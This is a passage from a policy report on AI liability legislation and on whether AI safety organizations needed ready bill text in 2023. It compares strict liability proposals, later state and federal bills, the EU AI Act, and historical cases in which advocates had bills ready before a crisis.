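In a May 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil considered the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability. He answered that if frontier AI does more good than harm, it should be profitable to build even when developers pay for the harm. This is only partly convincing, because developers don't collect all the benefits. If a model helps scientists find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients, while the developer pays for every accident. Some useful models might therefore never be built.

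Weil makes a better argument in a later exchange with Frazier, also published by the Institute for Law & AI. He notes that liability grows with the actual risk, so legislators don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. A skeptic who expects no catastrophes should expect strict liability for them to cost almost nothing. This argument might have been useful in 2023, when members of Congress disagreed about the danger.

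Weil analyzed possible reforms in his paper. The Center for AI Policy's bill, online by March 2024, was probably the first complete text from an AI safety organization to include liability rules. In August 2023 the center had planned to make developers strictly liable for severe harms, and the finished bill seems to have been just as ambitious. Mowshowitz supported civil liability in principle but thought the center had set its terms "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity", and would be wise to compromise.

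Mowshowitz welcomed the new agency's power to require insurance, which would help victims of a company that couldn't afford to pay them. But the center never settled how much coverage to require or how large the deductible could be, as Green-Lowe later acknowledged. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments to California's policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that victims can't successfully sue has little to insure against.

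### A hospital attack under four sets of rules

Suppose a criminal gang abroad pays for access to a frontier model and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital group's network. The attack takes the network down for nine days. A patient dies because her ambulance has to go to a hospital farther away, and the hospital group loses $40 million. The police never find the gang, so the patient's family and the hospital group both sue the model's developer.

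| Rules | What the victims must prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer was careless, its carelessness caused the harm, and the gang's crime doesn't relieve it of responsibility | The developer if they prove all this; otherwise perhaps the hospital group, if its own security was careless |
| Section 230 bill, June 2023 | The same | The same |
| Institute for Law & AI's proposal, November 2023 | The attack was on critical infrastructure and the model helped cause the harm | The developer, and possibly a company that deployed the model |
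| Center for AI Policy's bill, March 2024 | Probably that the harm was severe and the model helped cause it | The developer, or its insurer if the agency had required coverage |

The gang's involvement is the main obstacle to a negligence claim. Arnold warned that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act as the real cause of the harm and not hold the developer liable. The patient's family might do better to sue the hospital group, especially if it had ignored a known flaw. The hospital group's own claim against the developer has a further problem, because many courts don't allow negligence claims for lost income without physical injury or property damage.

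The June 2023 bill would have made almost no difference to the family's case, because they would still have had to prove that the developer was careless. The bill would have stopped the developer from claiming protection under Section 230, but that defense was already weak. Section 230 covers other people's content, and the developer's own model produced the advice.

Under the institute's proposal, the developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had tested the model and monitored its customers properly. The outcome would depend largely on the definition of critical infrastructure. Arnold's examples were energy, elections and water systems, so a hospital network might or might not count. The victims would also have to show that the model made a difference to the attack. If the flaw was well known and the gang could have found it with an ordinary web search, the developer would have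 a decent defense even under strict liability.

The center's 2024 bill was probably the most favorable to the victims, but its effect would depend on its threshold for severe harm. A law written for catastrophes might not cover one death and $40 million in losses, and the family would then have to prove negligence.

### Later bills in Congress and the states

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would set legal standards for AI products. It is unrelated to a 2023 bill of the same name, which Lenhart lists as a plan for chief AI officers in federal agencies.

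The later bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. It would make contract terms that waive victims' rights unenforceable. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This protects victims but could leave a small business paying for a bankrupt laboratory's mistake. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and appears to have stayed there.

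The Rhode Island bill *H 5224*, dated 29 January 2025, was closer to Weil's approach. It would make developers of covered models strictly liable unless they show that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The similarity doesn't prove that Weil supplied any of the wording.

In the hospital case, a human security consultant who knowingly helped the gang would fail that standard. But if the gang had posed as the hospital's own security testers, a careful human might have believed them, and the developer could avoid paying. The bill, which doesn't appear to have become law, judges the model's behavior much as a court would judge a person's, so it is less strict than its name suggests.

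California succeeded with a smaller change, AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It prevents developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Arnold had asked Congress for something similar two years earlier. The bill's sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, neither of which is an AI safety organization in this report's sense. The law doesn't create strict liability, so the hospital's victims would still have to prove negligence.

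Some legislators proposed reducing developers' liability instead. Illinois's SB 3444 would limit developers' liability for catastrophes if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore face less liability than under ordinary negligence law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines critical harm to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. OpenAI supported the bill, and efforts to strengthen liability law also give companies a chance to push for weaker rules.

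### Whether all 50 states needed text

In 2025, Green-Lowe listed strict liability for AI among good policies that, to his knowledge, nobody had adequately worked out. He acknowledged that a few states had considered changes, but argued that it should be "a 50-state project", with specific language ready for every legislature.

TCAI's *2025 AI Duty of Care & Liability Bills*, a tracker from an advocacy group, counted 11 AI liability bills in 10 states by mid-March 2025. The count includes bills on duties of care that may have had little to do with strict liability or catastrophes. But Rhode Island's bill already contained strict liability wording that other states could have copied.

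In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a seven-page template written for any state, with a blank for the state's name. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as Weil had proposed, and applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

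The hospital attack would qualify only under the last heading. The bill covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's public health, so a hospital group that treats much of a small state's population would probably count but a single clinic would not. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the bill exempts independent deployers, and it voids contracts that make them cover a frontier developer's liability.

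The Future of Life Institute wrote statutory text, but it has two drafting problems that a legislature's lawyers could fix quickly. The text defines a "frontier AI model" but applies several clauses to a "high-capability AI model", a term it never defines. One of those clauses makes developers liable for openly released models, so a company could argue that it's unclear which releases the clause covers. The bill also lets victims sue over a "violation" of a section that assigns liability but doesn't prohibit anything.

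The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) gives states a second option, treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Together, the two bills come close to what Green-Lowe wanted, more than three years after Altman's testimony. Their length suggests that AI safety organizations could have written a basic liability bill in 2023, even with very few lawyers, if they had made it a priority.

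But filling in the blank won't be enough in every state. States differ in how they divide payment among defendants and whether they cap punitive damages. Louisiana has a civil code instead of a common-law tradition, and under its article on neighboring property, only pile driving and blasting with explosives count as "ultrahazardous" activities. A bill that declares AI abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law of this State" would need different wording in Louisiana.

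## Groups that did have bill text in 2023

Opponents of algorithmic discrimination had a complete federal bill to support about seven years before the Future of Life Institute's liability templates, and several other campaigns had statutory text ready by 2023. What happened to these drafts is some evidence of what a finished draft could have done for AI safety organizations.

### The bills Congress already had

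Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, first circulated her inventory of federal proposals relevant to generative AI on 3 August 2023 and last updated it on 24 October. It contains 42 bills (counting House and Senate versions of the same bill as one), two frameworks and a staff report. She left out bills on intellectual property, the semiconductor supply chain, media literacy, financial services and the workforce, so Congress had more AI bills than the inventory lists.

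| Subject | Bills | Example of what one would do |
|---|---|---|
| New agencies and licensing | 3 | Create a commission to regulate digital platforms |
| Councils, commissions and reports | 6 | Appoint a bipartisan commission to recommend AI rules |
| Risk assessment and transparency | 11 | Require labels on AI-generated images and video |
| Data protection | 3 | Strengthen children's privacy online |
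| Product design and banned uses | 10 | Bar federal spending on nuclear launches by AI without meaningful human control |
| Research and other public benefits | 5 | Give researchers outside industry computing power and data |
| Competition | 1 | Stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products |
| Government purchasing | 1 | Make each agency name a senior official for emerging technology |
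| Defense and intelligence | 2 | Set policies for intelligence agencies' use of AI |

All 42 bills count as statutory text on the four-level scale. The frameworks were the Blumenthal-Hawley document and Schumer's plan, which Lenhart thought "lacks reference to concrete policies". The report came from Senator Bill Cassidy's committee staff, who argued that a single set of rules for all AI would stifle innovation.

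Although these bills were complete, none of the 42 would have required developers to get a license for a general-purpose model or test one for dangerous abilities before release. The bills closest to AI safety organizations' concerns mostly called for studies or plans. The National AI Commission Act, sponsored by Representatives Lieu, Buck and Eshoo, would have directed its commissioners to consider whether a new body could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd wanted health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or chemical weapons.

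An intelligence bill went a little further by giving the president 180 days to set up a way for AI companies, their customers and independent researchers to warn the government about dangers such as AI-designed pathogens. This system resembled the reporting office that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy later proposed, except that the bill didn't require companies to report anything.

Lenhart thought Congress seemed to be using commissions and reports partly to deal with long-term or existential threats, which she found reasonable at the time. Bills on nearer problems, such as deceptive political advertisements, more often imposed duties. So although Congress had plenty of AI legislation, there was a gap in the area AI safety organizations worked on.

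Fifteen of the 42 bills were reintroductions from earlier Congresses. Lenhart found no major or meaningful changes related to generative AI in 11 of them. A sponsor can reintroduce an old bill in a day, but its definitions may not fit a new product. Lenhart thought the Kids Online Safety Act probably no longer covered generative AI tools after a committee changed it in July 2023.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

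The Algorithmic Accountability Act was on its third version by 2023. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the original on 10 April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to write rules requiring companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, accuracy, privacy and security. For example, a large employer that used software to screen job applicants might have had to check whether the software rejected women more often than equally qualified men, and fix it if so.

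The bill also specified which companies it covered. According to *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2019), it applied to companies under the FTC's authority with more than $50 million in annual revenue. Data brokers and companies with data on more than 1 million consumers or their devices were covered regardless of revenue.

The sponsors rewrote the Algorithmic Accountability Act for February 2022 after speaking with dozens of experts, advocacy groups and others. The new text was clearer about which algorithms and companies it covered and more detailed about what the companies' reports should contain, according to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Representative Yvette Clarke, 2022). It added a public database of the systems and 75 FTC staff to enforce the law. The sponsors'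 offices controlled the text. Outsiders clearly influenced it, but it is unclear whether any of them supplied clauses.

Publishing the text also brought objections early. BSA (2022), a software industry group, wanted the bill to target high-risk systems clearly and to divide responsibility sensibly between the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. The sponsors had more than a year to consider these objections before the bill was reintroduced. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy was still learning from blog comments in August 2023 that its definition of frontier AI didn't work.

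Wyden, Booker and Clarke introduced the third version on 21 September 2023, eight days after Schumer's first forum. They emphasized that it covered generative AI that companies used for critical decisions, such as those about housing or jobs. *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023) lists ten Senate cosponsors, up from six in 2022, and many supporters, including Consumer Reports, the Anti-Defamation League and Encode Justice.

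All the cosponsors it lists were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Policymakers’ Recent Actions Seek to Regulate AI*, a law firm's commentary, suggested that the bill could join a larger package from Schumer or move alone, but it did neither. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) page shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

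Wyden reintroduced the bill in June 2025, and Clarke followed in September. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) page lists 31 House sponsors, again all Democrats, and shows the bill still pending in committee. After more than six years, the sponsors had better text and reliable supporters, but they had not won over Republicans.

### Two bills for a digital regulator

Senator Michael Bennet had a bill ready when Altman testified to senators on 16 May 2023 that he supported a new agency for AI. Two days later, Bennet reintroduced his Digital Platform Commission Act, with Peter Welch as cosponsor. The idea of such an agency had "gained steam" after the hearing, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). Under Kingdon's theory, a bill should be ready before lawmakers become receptive, as Bennet's was.

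Bennet had first introduced the text a year earlier, in May 2022, to deal with social media and other platforms, and its supporters had been working on the idea for longer. In 2019, Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that endorsed the bill, published a book arguing for a digital platform law. Another supporter was Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones.

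Bennet's regulator would have had five commissioners, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They could have written rules, investigated and fined companies, and placed extra duties on "systemically important" platforms, according to *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2022). The bill therefore settled many of the institutional questions that the Blumenthal-Hawley framework left open 16 months later.

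Bennet's staff changed the text for 2023 to deal with AI. Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) reports that the definition of an "algorithmic process" explicitly included algorithmically generated content, and that certain platforms would have to publish risk assessments and undergo audits. Lenhart doubted that this was enough, because the bill still defined a platform as an "intermediary" and she thought a service in which one person talks to a chatbot might not meet that definition. If she was right, the bill might not have covered ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's maker had prompted its reintroduction.

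In July, Senators Warren and Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The 158-page bill gathered many ideas from earlier bills on competition, privacy and content moderation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*. Its main new idea was an office to license dominant platforms. Executives would have to certify every year that their company was obeying the law, and a company that repeatedly broke it could lose its license.

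This was the only licensing text in Lenhart's inventory, and it had a Republican sponsor. The license requirement depended on a company's size and market power, not on what its models could do, so a small laboratory with a very dangerous model would not have needed a license. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, compared American AI proposals with the regulation of drugs and medical devices. It found that none of the proposals would let a regulator prohibit the development of particular kinds of AI system.

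The Center for AI Safety wrote in its September 2023 newsletter that these bills would probably apply to AI companies but didn't require them to test new models before release or disclose their training data. It suggested that amending the Bennet bill could give the new agency a clearer mandate over AI. The newsletter didn't include any wording for the amendments, although a page of them would have been much less work than a complete licensing bill.

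On 19 September, six days after the first forum, Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer to recommend his own bill. He later joined Welch, Warren and Graham in another letter asking for a digital regulator, according to the Benton Institute's *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency*. Schumer had two finished bills to choose from and four senators from both parties asking him to act.

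Neither bill became law. LegiScan's page for the Warren-Graham bill, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. Industry opposition is one likely reason. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, two earlier bills to regulate technology companies had broad bipartisan support but never got a vote, after the industry spent $37 million lobbying against them. The bibliography for IDDP's *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (2026) shows that scholars were still recommending a new regulator that year.

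### Fake performers and fake candidates

The NO FAKES Act began with much less preparation. At a July 2023 hearing on copyright, Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis said they intended to draft a law to protect intellectual property from AI-generated content. They wanted "baseline" legislation by the end of that Congress, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). On 12 October, they and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar released a discussion draft, bill text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing it.

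The draft gave people a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and let them sue anyone who produced one without permission. The right would last for 70 years after death. The senators could build on laws in many states that already protected people from the unauthorized commercial use of their names and faces. Record companies and Hollywood actors were obvious allies. An AI-generated song imitating Drake and The Weeknd had alarmed the companies in April, and the actors were on strike that autumn, partly over digital copies of themselves.

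So two senators with a clear subject and organized supporters went from intending to write a bill to having a draft in about three months. An AI safety organization didn't necessarily need a drafted bill in May 2023 to have one in Congress by the autumn, but it did need senators who had decided to write one. The sponsors formally introduced NO FAKES in July 2024, but it didn't pass in that Congress, and they had to reintroduce it in April 2025. Tennessee moved faster. In March 2024, five months after the federal draft came out, its governor signed a law protecting voices from AI imitation.

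States were also quicker to act on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of candidates. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had endorsed the Warren-Graham bill, offered state legislators a model law on the subject. Such a law can be short and doesn't need a new agency. It has to define a deceptive fake and specify how close to an election the rule applies, whether a label makes a fake legal, and who can sue or prosecute.

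Five states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2023: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. By the end of 2025, 28 did. Texas and California passed theirs in 2019, when Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election and California let candidates sue over fakes in the last 60 days. Later legislators could copy those laws, Public Citizen's model or each other, so the count is evidence that this kind of text passed easily, but not that the states used Public Citizen's version.

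Some of it has since failed in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two 2024 California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated free speech protections. A legislature can pass a model law quickly, before anyone has tested whether it is constitutional.

Legislation on the same subject did worse in Congress. In September 2023, Klobuchar, Coons, Hawley and Susan Collins introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would have banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated recordings of federal candidates to influence an election. It had two sponsors from each party and needed no new agency. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, but it never became law. The state bills covered about the same subject and their text was about as ready, so the choice of legislature better explains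 the different result.

### Amending a bill in Brussels

AI safety organizations in Europe had an easier drafting job. The European Commission published its proposed AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to amend it and agree on a final version. An outside group could propose a new article or a change to an existing one, without having to find a sponsor, design an agency or persuade anyone that there should be a law.

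The European Commission's draft AI Act had an obvious gap. It regulated AI mainly by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was "high-risk" and had to meet strict requirements. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer could have avoided most of these duties. The Future of Life Institute raised this problem in 2021 and asked for the act to cover general-purpose systems. It later argued that the duties should fall on the companies that develop such models as well as on the smaller businesses that build products with them.

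The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its version in 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. That September, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed dividing general-purpose models into tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most capable. In November, the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with self-regulation, but the negotiators kept binding rules in the December agreement.

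The final act has two main levels of duty for general-purpose models:

- All developers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Openly released models are exempt from some of this.
- Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes those above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

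This is broadly close to what both groups had asked for. Members of the Parliament, several governments and many academics wanted something similar, so the resemblance doesn't prove that negotiators used the groups' wording. The act also requires much less than the licensing that the Center for AI Policy wanted. A developer has to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, but doesn't need its permission to train or release one. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

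### How far the comparison goes

The American cases are fairly strong evidence that having text ready was not enough to get a comprehensive federal law in 2023. Bennet's bill is the clearest example. He released it within two days of the hearing and then took it directly to the Senate majority leader, but it never left committee. If a safety group had given a friendly senator a polished licensing bill that May, it would probably have stalled in committee too.

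But these cases can't show that having bill text was useless. They were mostly about discrimination, competition and children's safety, which the parties had argued about for years, and the companies knew what they stood to lose. Catastrophic risk was a newer issue, neither party had a settled position on it, and the head of OpenAI was asking for a license requirement. A frontier AI bill might have met less resistance for a few months, although OpenAI could have supported licensing in general and still opposed the bill's specific terms.

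Opposition doesn't explain every failure, either. The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers outside industry access to computing power and data, and few companies had reason to oppose it. A task force that Congress had created to plan the project finished its roadmap in January 2023, and members of both parties introduced the bill that summer. It still didn't pass before that Congress ended. Bills need floor time to pass, and most don't get it, even when they are popular.

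Lessons from the success of state deepfake laws are just as hard to apply to frontier AI. Legislators could imagine being the victim of a fake recording, but few expected to be attacked with an AI-designed virus. The deepfake laws also cost almost nothing to administer. With 50 state legislatures, a campaign could lose in 20 of them every year and still look successful, because a count of the laws that passed leaves out the defeats. Advocates may also have chosen to write model text on election deepfakes because they expected it to pass, in which case the text was partly a result of good prospects rather than their cause.

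Groups in Europe needed less text, but they also had a government already committed to passing a law. Copying the AI Act's articles into an American bill in 2023 would have solved the drafting problem without creating that commitment in the United States.

SB 1047 may be a fairer comparison than any of these because it was about frontier AI. California's legislature passed it in less than seven months despite industry lobbying. This is only one bill, which the governor then vetoed, in a state where one party held large majorities in both chambers. Still, it suggests that complete bill text on catastrophic risk could get much further in Sacramento than the Bennet or Warren-Graham bills got in Washington.

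## Movements that kept bills ready before a crisis

Several American laws passed soon after a disaster, with backing from people who had been promoting a bill on the subject for years. Their timing fits fairly well with the idea that advocates should write a bill early, keep it up to date and have it ready when Kingdon's policy window opens. However, legislators often passed something quite different from what the advocates had prepared.

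| Law | First text | Event | Result | Time after the event | How much of the draft survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | June 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Signed 25 June 1938 | About 8 months | Much of it in weaker form, but Congress left advertising to another agency and added the main drug safety rule after the deaths |
| Drug amendments of 1962 | 1961 | Thalidomide story reaches the US front pages, July 1962 | Signed 10 October 1962 | About 3 months | The rules on testing drugs, but few of those on prices |
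| Oil Pollution Act | July 1975 | *Exxon Valdez* spill, 24 March 1989 | Signed 18 August 1990 | Almost 17 months | The basic design, without the limits on state laws |
| Model State Emergency Health Powers Act | 23 October 2001 | Attacks of 11 September 2001, then the anthrax letters | Versions enacted or expected soon in 20 states and Washington, DC, by 1 October 2002 | Up to about a year | It varied by state |
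| Abortion trigger laws | 2005 to 2022, depending on the state | Supreme Court overturns *Roe v. Wade*, 24 June 2022 | Already enacted; the first took effect that day | From a few hours to about 2 months, where courts allowed it | All of it at first, though some states later amended theirs |
| Atomic Energy Act | Summer 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Signed 1 August 1946 | Almost a year | Congress replaced the draft with a rival bill |

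### The food and drug law of 1938

Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, started the campaign for a new food and drug law soon after Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. The existing law, from 1906, let companies sell a drug without testing it first. The law professor Cavers recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that he and two other outside lawyers began drafting with government officials in late March. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the result on 12 June. The group wrote a complete federal bill in less than three months, but the officials had enforced the old law for years and knew where it failed.

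The hurry caused trouble in April, when the drafters met representatives of the drug and food industries but had no finished wording to show them. This disappointed the companies and made them suspicious. Cavers came to think that the drafters should have circulated a complete draft first, even if that meant missing the special session of Congress. Two committee chairmen declined to sponsor the bill, and Copeland later admitted that he hadn't read all of it before he introduced it.

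Copeland spent the next five years trading parts of the bill for support. Publishers feared that official quality grades for food would hurt the advertising of branded goods, so he gave up the plan to set several grades for each product. Medicine companies complained that the government could seize the same product in many places at once, forcing them to defend it in many courts. In 1935, senators voted 44 to 29 to restrict the practice. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insect sprays, wanted judges to be able to review the official limits on poison. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising. In June 1936, the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on that issue, and the bill failed in that Congress.

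In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing the safety of its solvent, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II*, an official history from the Food and Drug Administration. Cavers, writing about a year after the deaths, put the toll at 73 or more. The government could seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir" but didn't contain the required alcohol.

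Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of Copeland's bills. After the disaster, Copeland introduced a separate bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe, and a House committee put a fuller version into the main bill. So the advocates did not have the law's most important drug rule ready before the crisis, and legislators added it in response.

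It is less clear how much the older parts of the bill gained from the public anger. According to the FDA's history, the outcry pushed the whole bill through Congress. But Cavers, who had seen the fight from inside, wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt some law would pass. The apple growers were still winning votes in the House in June 1938. The Senate had also passed Copeland's separate new-drug bill without debate that May, so Congress might have dealt with untested drugs even without the five years of work on the larger bill.

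### Kefauver and thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he was worried about the price of medicines. One witness, a former company executive, said the industry's advertising was bad but some of the products didn't even work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill to deal with prices and give the FDA more control over how companies tested their drugs. FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill. The White House didn't support it at first either.

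Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women in many countries took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it since 1960 because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. American newspapers paid little attention until July 1962, when Senator Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. Kefauver wanted to revive a bill that was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed the final version on 10 October, according to the FDA.

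Thalidomide had been a scandal abroad for months, and Kefauver made it one in the United States when he had a bill to offer. An AI safety organization with good press contacts could in principle do the same, but it would need an equally shocking story.

He got much less than he had asked for. Legislators removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases. In October, Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that the new law wouldn't lower the price of any drug and might raise some by a few cents. Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide, according to an oral history at the National Library of Medicine.

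But Kefauver's bill does seem to have affected how Congress responded to thalidomide. The law's most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* also points out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market using the 1938 law. Congress probably adopted the effectiveness rule because Kefauver had already spent three years making the case for it. Other parts of the law responded to the scandal more directly. The manufacturer had given thalidomide to over 1,000 American doctors, who tried it on thousands of patients, and the new law required closer supervision of such trials and the patients' informed consent.

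### An oil spill bill that waited fourteen years

The oil spill bill was almost 14 years old when the accident happened that finally got it through Congress. Representative Walter Jones, who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, recounts its history with some bitterness in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The Ford administration sent Congress a draft on 3 July 1975, and the basic design changed little afterwards. Whoever spilled the oil would pay for the damage up to a limit, whether or not they had been careless, and a fund financed by the oil industry would cover the rest.

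Jones's committee approved a version of the bill in every Congress from then on, and the full House did so in five of them. The main obstacle, which better drafting could not remove, was a disagreement about whether the federal law should replace the states' own liability rules and cleanup funds. Supporters of a single national system thought overlapping laws would confuse spillers, victims and insurers. States worried that the federal program would be inadequate, and the Senate mostly sided with the states.

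Three large spills did not settle the matter either. The tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground near Nantucket in December 1976, and the House passed a bill by 322 votes to 59 in September 1977. The *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off France in March 1978. The Senate passed a different version of the bill that October, ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile it with the House bill. In June 1979, a well in the Gulf of Mexico began leaking. It leaked for nine months and released at least 125 million gallons, but no law followed.

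In 1980, hazardous waste took priority over the oil bill. Toxic waste had been discovered at Love Canal in New York State, and Congress was rushing to pass a law. Jones and his allies added their oil provisions to the waste bill, but negotiators removed them in return for a promise from Senate leaders to act quickly the following year. Republicans then won control of the Senate, so the leaders who had made the promise could no longer keep it. The new Reagan administration opposed the oil bill until 1984. Jones complained that the waste law had even taken the oil fund's original nickname, "Superfund".

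The waste law is a counterexample. Jones's committee had argued that hazardous substances deserved the same thorough study that oil had received, and that the oil bill shouldn't wait for that study. Congress passed the waste bill, the less prepared of the two, because more people were worried about toxic waste at the time.

Jones introduced a new version, H.R. 1465, on 16 March 1989. Eight days later, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons into Alaskan waters, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the government's ocean agency. Even with a bill already introduced, the law took almost 17 months after the spill. By June 1990, the House and Senate had each passed a bill and were deadlocked over the differences. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, suggested that new accidents off New York and Galveston might help. Both chambers passed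 the compromise with no votes against it, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August.

The Oil Pollution Act kept the liability rules and the industry's fund, but it also let the states keep their own laws. Three months after the spill, Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 to override state laws, at least on liability. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the act, described this dispute as an insurmountable obstacle before the accident. Fourteen years of drafting had saved Congress the work of designing a compensation system, but the spill and the smaller ones that followed made legislators willing to give up the provision they had been fighting over.

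### Emergency powers after September 2001

The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act was in preparation but not quite ready when the crisis came. Its first draft is dated 23 October 2001, six weeks after the September attacks and less than three weeks after doctors diagnosed the first anthrax victim. A week later, the federal health department said the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had led the work for six months, which means it began around April (HHS, 2001).

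The lead drafter was Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who ran a center on public health law at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities. By his account in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Gostin, 2002), he was already writing a broader model law on public health. He had surveyed existing state laws and found many were decades old and differed from one disease to the next. The broader law was not due until October 2003, so the health department wanted something faster. The drafters borrowed wording from existing statutes and used lessons from two simulated biological attacks and an April 2001 conference of experts.

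Gostin and the six other drafters he names, backed by a government agency and funded by a foundation, produced a bill that legislators could use almost at once. AI safety organizations could have copied this approach more easily than Copeland's five-year campaign. They would have needed to finish the research and choose the main policies in advance, but could have left the final wording until lawmakers asked for it.

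The act would let a governor declare a public health emergency if a biological attack or a new or returning disease threatened to kill or disable large numbers of people. Officials could then take over or close facilities, and vaccinate, treat and quarantine people. The legislature could end the emergency by majority vote. States could adopt whichever parts of the act they wanted.

By 1 October 2002, legislators had introduced bills based on the act in 36 states and Washington, DC. Gostin counts 20 states, plus Washington, where a version had become law or soon would. That is a lot for one year, but his count is generous because it includes bills that had not yet passed and any law that the act had "influenced".

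Early enthusiasm was also a poor predictor of passage. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* listed six states where governors or legislators had called for adoption within a few months. Of these, only Minnesota is among Gostin's 20. In California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, legislators had introduced bills but not passed them. Nevada is on neither of his lists, perhaps because its legislature doesn't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years.

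The American Civil Liberties Union called the act a throwback to a time before the law protected basic fairness, and Gostin concedes that critics on the left and right attacked it. His center published a second draft on 21 December. Fast drafting had postponed much of the argument about civil liberties until after publication, as it had postponed the argument with industry in 1933.

### Laws that waited for the end of *Roe*

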